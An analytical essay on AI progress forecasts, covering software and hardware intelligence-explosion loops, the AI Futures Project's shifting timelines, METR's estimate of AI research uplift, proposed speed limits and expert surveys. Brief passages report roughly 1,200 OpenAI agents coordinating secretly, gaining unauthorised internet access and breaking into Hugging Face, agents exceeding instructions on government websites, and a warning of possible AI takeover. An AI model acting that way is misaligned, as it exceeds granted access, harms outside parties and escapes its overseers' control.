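Even a modest error in the predicted pace of AI progress changes the predicted length of a takeoff. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the 65% estimate to 75%.

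### Better chips, and more of them

AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC do, and the better chips then train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate chip factories and mine the raw materials.

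| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates progress by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and produce the chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold |

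The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating. Historically, each doubling of research effort on hardware has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, a much better return than most estimates for software. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes the next doubling faster. Davidson and colleagues call all their numbers very rough, and the odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

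They expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can train it on recordings of their own employees' work, but much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Hardware experiments also take place in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

A better chip design also takes time to raise the world's total AI computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimate from NVIDIA's sales that manufacturers need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. If a new design is twice as powerful, a year of production triples the total, whereas the old design would have doubled it. The total after a year is therefore only 50% higher than it would have been with the old design.

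The physical limits are far away. For software, the group assumes that the first AI at the level of top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would give a 100,000-fold gain, and they guess that a further ten-million-fold gain is possible. Current types of chips might improve 100-fold. A millionfold gain would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold by capturing all the sun's output.

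Without the solar energy from space, the three factors multiply to 10²³. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so progress could continue at that rate for 23 years before reaching the limits. Faster progress would reach them sooner.

A forecaster who doubts that software alone can sustain an explosion may therefore still expect one later. Davidson and colleagues describe a "gradual" scenario in which progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as AI takes over chip design and then production. In their "bumpy" scenario, a burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold gain, and hardware slowly becomes the main source of progress. In both, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways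 to build chips and factories much faster.

The loops would also differ in which groups gained power. One American company with enough chips could control a software explosion. A hardware explosion would need the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that included production would probably involve China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly.

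### The size and effects of a jump

According to Chan and colleagues, once AI does all the research, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. At the tenfold pace they calculate, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

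They conclude that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing forward by years or decades. It could also bring dangers forward faster than the defenses against them. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to make, distribute and administer the vaccine. In cybersecurity, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI.

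As people do less of the research, they could also lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. The group cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A third danger is that one company or state gets so far ahead that rivals, courts and legislatures can no longer restrain it. Its rivals might anticipate this and attack first.

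All of these dangers could arise before AI transforms the economy. For example, a system that was superhuman only at hacking could give a state a decisive advantage while most businesses worked much as before.

### Why the last steps could be slow

Chan and colleagues also explain why even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and new products have to comply with regulations. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for research that AI can do and seven for trials and approval. Instant research would bring the drug to patients in seven years, only 1.4 times as fast. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to pass their trials, or by developing many at once, but each drug would still take seven years.

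Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* presents the underlying dispute as being about whether AI might change the world mainly through superhuman researchers, a "country of geniuses", or mainly by automating everyday mental and physical work. Superhuman research could begin in a few data centers, while automating everyday work needs AI that can handle unfamiliar situations, along with robots, equipment and businesses willing to reorganize.

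Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long emphasized the difficulty of automating everyday work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected at the time that annual US economic growth would not exceed 5% until about 2055 to 2060. He pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often harder for machines than chess or mathematics. AI could recall advanced facts but failed at simple tasks that depended on context.

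In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away and an intelligence explosion was implausible. They still expected automation to eventually make the economy double every year or two.

### Erdil's 20% and his 2040 median

By November 2026, Erdil had moved his dates earlier. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion by then above 50%. As Patel presents it, they differ mainly in how much they believe in a software intelligence explosion. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect AI to gain many orders of magnitude from a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data.

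Erdil's two numbers are consistent. If every explosion before 2029 leads to full automation by 2040, those cases account for 20 of the 50 percentage points that a 2040 median requires. The other 30 must come from the 80% of cases with no early explosion, so full automation must arrive by 2040 in three eighths of them. A steady chance of about 4% a year from 2029 would be enough.

Under the same assumptions, Erdil's median depends heavily on the software loop. With no chance of an early explosion, the 4% a year would give a median of about 2045, only five years later than his 2040. But if he raised the chance of an early explosion from 20% to just over 50%, his median would fall to about 2029, without any change in his views on robots, common sense or ordinary jobs. Two people can therefore publish medians more than a decade apart because they disagree about one uncertain probability. Erdil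 and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely, and that either one is high enough to need a serious plan.

### Three claims that people bundle together

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that many people in AI safety accept together: AI will soon automate AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. If the first claim has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

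Each claim also predicts both a direction of change and its speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to skeptics, partly because predictions of the largest and fastest change in history should require extraordinary evidence, and because electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. But he thinks the best skeptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale. They are compatible with a future in which AI research accelerates more gently, superintelligence is uneven and the economy changes over decades. He also thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so skeptics have to allow that they may be wrong.

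The economics blogger Noah Smith, who wrote a November 2026 post titled *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has grown skeptical of a safety debate that revolves around whether AI will become godlike almost instantly. Gradual progress could also produce AI that can design a dangerous virus, so that risk exists even without an explosion. But people would have far less time to prepare if such an AI arrived six months after the first warning signs rather than six years after. The speed of progress also greatly affects the date of a singularity.

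### Slowing down on purpose

People could also lengthen the interval deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), though he said progress would "still seem fast". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

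Under the proposal, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards.

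Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if AI needs six more generations to escape human control and all progress stops during each wait. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. By the same calculation, the longer waits would add 12 to 18 months, and 18 months would more than double the length of a one-year takeoff.

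In practice, progress would not stop, because researchers would keep using the previous model. The last column below assumes that labor uplift grows ninefold a year and that labor and experiment compute matter equally.

| Wait for each model | Delay over six generations if progress stops | Slowdown in software research if the older model keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 4% |
| 60 days | 360 days | 17% |
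| 90 days | 540 days | 24% |

A fixed wait slows research more when progress is faster, because the older model is then further behind. If uplift were growing 81-fold a year, a 90-day wait would slow software research by 42%. The wait also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. With 90 days between rounds, at most about four generations a year could each help build the next, so the length of a round could not shrink toward zero as it would in a mathematical singularity.

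Each round could still bring a very large gain. The rule would also depend on what counts as "significantly greater" capability, since a company might improve its models in many small steps that each fall below the threshold. And if only one company waits, the delay mainly helps its competitors, unless they are far behind.

Development was also delayed in September 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expects to need more.

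A single two-week pause would delay later milestones by at most two weeks if work then resumed at the old pace. Repeated pauses would add up. If OpenAI lost two weeks every three months, a takeoff that needed 12 months of work would take about 14. The delay might be shorter, because researchers can analyze results and plan experiments while training is stopped, or longer if the company adds safety checks that slow every later run.

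A much longer slowdown would require government action. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development instead of a race. Kokotajlo discusses the plan in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. President Donald Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

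A median forecast can completely hide the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody intervenes and takeoff lasts one year, a 30% chance that mandatory waits extend it to two and a half years, and a 10% chance that an international agreement extends it to ten years. The median is one year, the same as if a slowdown were impossible, but the mean is 2.35 years.

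## How the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, labor uplift and research taste to forecast dates, and it has publicly explained its changes to those dates since April 2025. The dates first moved later, then earlier. The table shows forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who have taken part throughout. Where it gives two dates, the first is the median before the update.

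| Update | New evidence or method | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First model, using METR's time horizons | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2027, then 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | New model, with smaller early speed-ups from AI | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | METR's revised tasks; Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | AC | Late 2029, then mid-2028 | Early 2032, then mid-2030 |
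| August 2026 | Coding uplift and company revenue | AC | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | SAR | End of 2028, then 2027 | After 2028, then 2027 |

The November change was larger than the difference in years, because a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder (AC). In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding by mid-2028. In November, the whole group thought AI would probably replace even the best human researchers before the end of 2027.

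### A scenario faster than its authors' medians

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* so that readers wouldn't mistake the year in its title for their median forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower.

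The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, which may have made it faster still. A commenter in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* points out that picking the most likely next step every time gives too early a date, because delays can be much longer than the most likely delay but not much shorter.

For example, a takeoff might have five independent steps, each of which most likely takes three months but takes six on average. A scenario that gives every step its most likely length lasts 15 months. If the lengths follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, the most likely total is 27 months.

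### How the first model reached a date

The 2025 model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways, and the simpler one extrapolated METR's time horizons. The write-up contained almost no equations, so in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked them out from the group's description and code.

The forecasters started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and projected its growth until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that at ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They then added a few months for such a system to become cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

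The AI Futures Project gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each curve takes, before the adjustments for cost and faster research. A year in the table means 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
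| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 trillion years | 19.8 years | 3.7 years |

The choice of horizon changes the middle column a lot but the last column only a little. On the shrinking curve, the doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, by which point the horizon is infinite.

Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on judgment to forecast the next step, from superhuman coder to SAR. They saw a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR. Otherwise, they expected people to need about four years to close the gap, perhaps because they would have to build new training tasks or invent methods that needed less data than current ones.

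AI would shorten those four years. They guessed that a superhuman coder would write experiment code about 100 times faster but speed up software research only fivefold, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. A SAR would speed it up 25-fold. With the speed-up growing from fivefold to 25-fold, the median gap shrank to under four months. The aggregate of four forecasts from the forecasting company FutureSearch was about six and a half months.

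### titotal's objections and Lifland's reply

titotal's main complaint was about the shrinking curve. Because it reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point, the data on current models hardly affect the answer. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was then mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although few numbers in the model mattered more.

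titotal found their reasons for expecting such a curve weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But shorter delays bring release dates closer together, so progress looks faster than it was. Another was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples and can find far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

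Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted some of the points but disagreed about method. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and promised other changes to the write-up. A revised model in June 2025 allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. titotal thought most of the objections still applied, but granted that a curve that eventually breaks down can be a fair approximation over a short period.

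The group has since conceded much of this. In August 2026, it wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for predicting an AC, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Lifland was also glad he had not followed the 2025 model too closely. That model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

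None of this shows that the 2025 dates were too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's first published graph, but that graph contained an error. So far, then, the horizon has grown about as fast as in the model, although a steady doubling time of about four months would fit the data as well as a shrinking one.

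### Why the December 2025 dates came later

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, covers both the timeline and the takeoff. It uses the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, adding to the labor of human programmers, and its research taste improves. Coding labor, research taste and experiment compute together determine how fast software improves, which in turn increases effective compute. A SAR arrives when AI has good enough coding skill and research taste to replace the best researchers.

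This model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The speed-up after full coding automation cannot bring that date forward, because it starts only once coding is fully automated.

If an AC is ten years away at the ordinary pace, and AI raises that pace steadily from 1 to 3 as the work proceeds, the AC arrives in 5.5 years. If the pace rises only to 1.5, it arrives in 8.1 years. The group has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping with software research when the scenario began, which is another reason to expect less progress in the early years.

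The forecasters replaced the model's takeoff estimate with shorter ones of their own. With Lifland's settings, the model's median time from AC to superintelligence was five years, but his own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Lifland later said his main reason for expecting a faster takeoff was that the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production. Such adjustments can be reasonable, but they mean the published takeoff forecasts came mostly from judgment.

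### Faster doublings in April 2026

Four months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median a year and a half earlier and Lifland's somewhat more. METR had revised its tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both men had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

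The faster doubling mattered more than the lower target. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the target to one year shortens this by another six months. The date in the full model moved less than in this simple calculation, partly because the model already included the possibility that later doublings would be faster.

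Other evidence also supported an earlier forecast. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Some researchers whom the AI Futures Project respects, working at AI companies, also kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave their opinions only a little weight because many other researchers expect it later.

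### Measuring uplift instead of time horizons

By August, the group had found two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version of this method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an AC.

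Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table shows the results for other values of current uplift and doubling time.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
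| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The uplift of 1.2 was the upper end of what Kokotajlo took from METR's trial, and the uplift of 4 was the average in Anthropic's staff survey. The surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had scored unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and then to five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

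The second new method used revenue. A leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecasters extended that relation and guessed what a company with an AC would earn.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. He guessed the inputs for all three, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have favored numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried to choose them before looking at the results. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures.

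Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group, trusted the model less. He lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%, mainly to allow for unknown problems. One reason he gave for an earlier date was a preliminary result from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

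The group also compared its scenario with real events again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI's contribution to software research was well behind most other measures.

### How METR's estimate becomes 1.7

On November 10, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They had concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

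The figure follows from METR's benchmark ratio of 1.9 if AI caused 80% of the gain. Starting from METR's rounder value of 2 changes it only slightly, to 1.8, as does dividing the gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. METR's own uncertainty matters far more, since its range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.6 with the same 80% share.

In the August model, the chance that AI would have sped up progress at least 1.7-fold by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

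By a rough calculation, if Kokotajlo's estimated coding uplift of 2 in August was right and the gain over 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 2.5 by mid-November. If all research labor had sped up that much, labor and experiment compute had equal weights, and software supplied two thirds of progress, the overall pace would have been 1.4 times the old one. A pace of 1.7 times the old one requires an uplift of about 4.2. Uplift in August must therefore have been much higher than Kokotajlo thought, grown much faster afterwards, or increased the overall pace more than this calculation allows. Lifland and colleagues examined several such explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

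### The methods behind the 2027 date

Since the August model had failed this test, the group estimated the arrival of a SAR in several other ways.

| Method | When a SAR arrives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Anthropic's recent pace |
| Labor uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Reports by Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | A graph from Anthropic |
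| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The recent speed-up or staff reports |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes a software intelligence explosion |
| August model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | AI's 1.7-fold contribution |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving at its recent rate, with no further help from automation. If AI in September 2026 were 20 months from matching the best researchers at the old pace, it would match them in May 2028. At twice that pace, it would take ten months and match them in July 2027. The group gets July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

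Extrapolating the trend in labor uplift gives the latest date. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March 2026 and 12 in October, which means it doubled roughly every four and a half months. At that rate it would be near 300 by mid-2028. Either the group thinks a SAR requires an enormous uplift, or it used a slower growth rate. It warns that staff may exaggerate the uplift, but also that growth may be faster than exponential.

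The automation levels come from an Anthropic graph of how the share of the company's research tasks at each level had changed over time. Extending those trends puts a SAR in late 2027, again without accounting for AI speeding up its own progress.

The fourth method measures how much each extra ECI point adds to AI's research uplift. That amount must have been growing lately, and the group assumes it will keep growing linearly. The method gives December 2027 if the staff reports are taken at face value. It gives July 2027 if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, because the trend is steeper when the same total gain happened in a single year.

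For the last method, the group ran the August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution reached METR's level in November 2026. Half of these runs produce a SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line date because automation continues to speed up progress in these runs and AI's taste usually starts higher. In the median run of those kept, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September.

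The P-Zero result gives that some support, but Anthropic's continued need for people to make the hardest advances counts against it.

### Why an earlier data point delays the SAR

The group then added a second condition, that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026. This moved the SAR later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May. The new condition removed these runs, which were growing faster than the data suggest.

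If the gain rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months, and the pace would reach five times normal in July 2027 if that trend continued. If the gain was 0.1 in May, it doubled every 2.1 months, and the pace would reach that level in April 2027. Changing the May estimate by 0.1 therefore moves the result by three months, and METR's November estimate is uncertain by much more than 0.1.

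Filtering also works only if the model is sound. A run may survive because it describes the world correctly or because several unlikely inputs happen to add up to 1.7. When a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, its structure may be wrong, and filtering cannot fix that. The February date is best read as what the August model would predict if METR is right and the model needs no changes.

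### How much depends on METR's assessment

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced their new dates more than anything else. The more likely METR was to report such a speed-up by mistake, the less its report should have changed those dates.

As a simple example, suppose a forecaster in August gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and thinks METR would have a 60% chance of reporting about 1.7 if the speed-up were that large. If METR would also have a 10% chance of reporting about 1.7 when the true speed-up was smaller, because of noisy benchmarks or a wrong guess about AI's share, the forecaster should now raise the 4% to 20%. If the chance of that mistake were only 2%, the forecaster should raise it to 56%. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would help an outsider choose between those error rates.

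The benchmark ratio is public, so the redactions matter most for the 80% share of the credit given to AI. If extra experiment compute lowers that share to 44%, AI's contribution falls to 1.4, about what Kokotajlo's August numbers implied under generous assumptions. That would remove most of the basis for the filtered model's early date.

Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. According to Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its usual trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

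This objection applies only partly to the straight-line extension of research taste, because that method depends on the faster pace but not on how much of it is due to AI. The pace must still last, though, and a company that raises experiment compute above its trend for a year may then be unable to buy chips fast enough to continue. The method is also less independent than it appears in the table, since the group used the filtered runs to judge which settings for it were plausible.

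Even without METR's estimate of the pace, the staff reports and Anthropic's automation graph suggest that a SAR will arrive between late 2027 and mid-2028. That would justify moving Kokotajlo's August median, which was the end of 2028, six months to a year earlier. It would be weaker support for the claim that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. The staff reports and the graph also come from the same company as METR's data.

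The staff reports are the weaker of the two. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work seven times as fast produce nearly three times as much research. Losing 91% of experiment compute would cut research by about the same factor, so Anthropic should prefer that loss to losing its models. Tadepalli suspects few of its researchers would agree.

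When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's compute to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. This works out to an uplift of about 1.3, far below 12. That figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

Mowshowitz thinks the mistake lay in the group's previous forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asks why forecasters needed three people from METR to believe them, or why a few points on one graph should move them so far. On this view, the group already had good evidence in August for an earlier date and gave it too little weight. Kokotajlo did discount Anthropic's surveys that month because he thought its employees probably overestimated their uplift, and METR's trials had given him good reason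 to think so.

Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it might seem. Cotra reached a similar conclusion from METR's public report, but Greenblatt helped with the modeling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft. Greenblatt had also supplied one of the uplift estimates that Kokotajlo used in August. The forecasters often disagree, but in November they were interpreting the same report.

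The group gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This forecast also assumes that more AI research is enough to get from SAR to TED-AI, so in the group's model faster research brings both dates forward. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. Many people who expect a long wait think AI will struggle to get good data in other fields, which METR's report doesn't address.

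## What other forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

METR's assessment of Anthropic also led forecasters outside the AI Futures Project to revise their forecasts, and several now expect AI to match the best human researchers within a few years. But in spring 2026, a panel of hundreds of experts and experienced forecasters expected a comparable milestone around the middle of the century. People on both sides have also made short-range predictions that can now be checked, and most of these underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

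### Four forecasts from November 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote that AI that matches the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), since it only has to match the experts.

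Patel changed his mind over about three months of debating the question on and off his podcast. He cites METR's estimate first, then OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers spend on agents and Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. AI's rapid progress in mathematics also strongly influenced him.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks that month and was interviewed by Patel. Mowshowitz counts the talks among the main reactions to METR's report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. The takeover claim is a warning about what could happen, not a median date.

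Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project calls a SAR in 2027 likely. The two views may differ little in practice, since forecasters at 45% and 55% would be on opposite sides of "likely" but could still make almost the same plans.

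The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports.

### When GPT-5 made a forecast later

Forecasters sometimes push their dates back after a new model is released. Greenblatt saw OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a reason to expect automated research later. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was possible, and it had not happened even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

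Forecasts can move later even when progress is faster than expected. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the new training methods will produce a huge jump. The forecaster puts the chance that AI will automate research by 2028 at 80% with the jump and 15% without it, which is about 35% overall. If a new model's performance rules out the jump, the forecast falls to 15%, even if that model is somewhat better than the old trend predicted.

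In hindsight, the fast scenario was not far off. Claude Opus 4.6 was released less than six months after GPT-5, and METR's estimate of its time horizon was above the eight hours that the scenario called for. By February, anyone who had ruled out the fast scenario because of GPT-5 had reason to reconsider.

### A panel whose median is 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026.

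The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

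The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' numbers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. Both dates are later than Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, although the milestones differ.

The panel's definition explains a little of the gap with Patel. It excludes systems that a company keeps for its own research and systems that cost ten times as much as a person. Panelists would also need time to agree. But none of this is likely to add twenty years, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI.

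| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as most panelists judge it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as most panelists judge it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
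| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

LEAP often asks people to predict what the panel will think, and such answers are easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. It corrected the wording after criticism (recorded in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Someone could give that answer because they were certain that opinion would split 23 to 77, or because they saw a 23% chance that every panelist would choose the rapid scenario, and only in the second case is 23% the probability of rapid progress.

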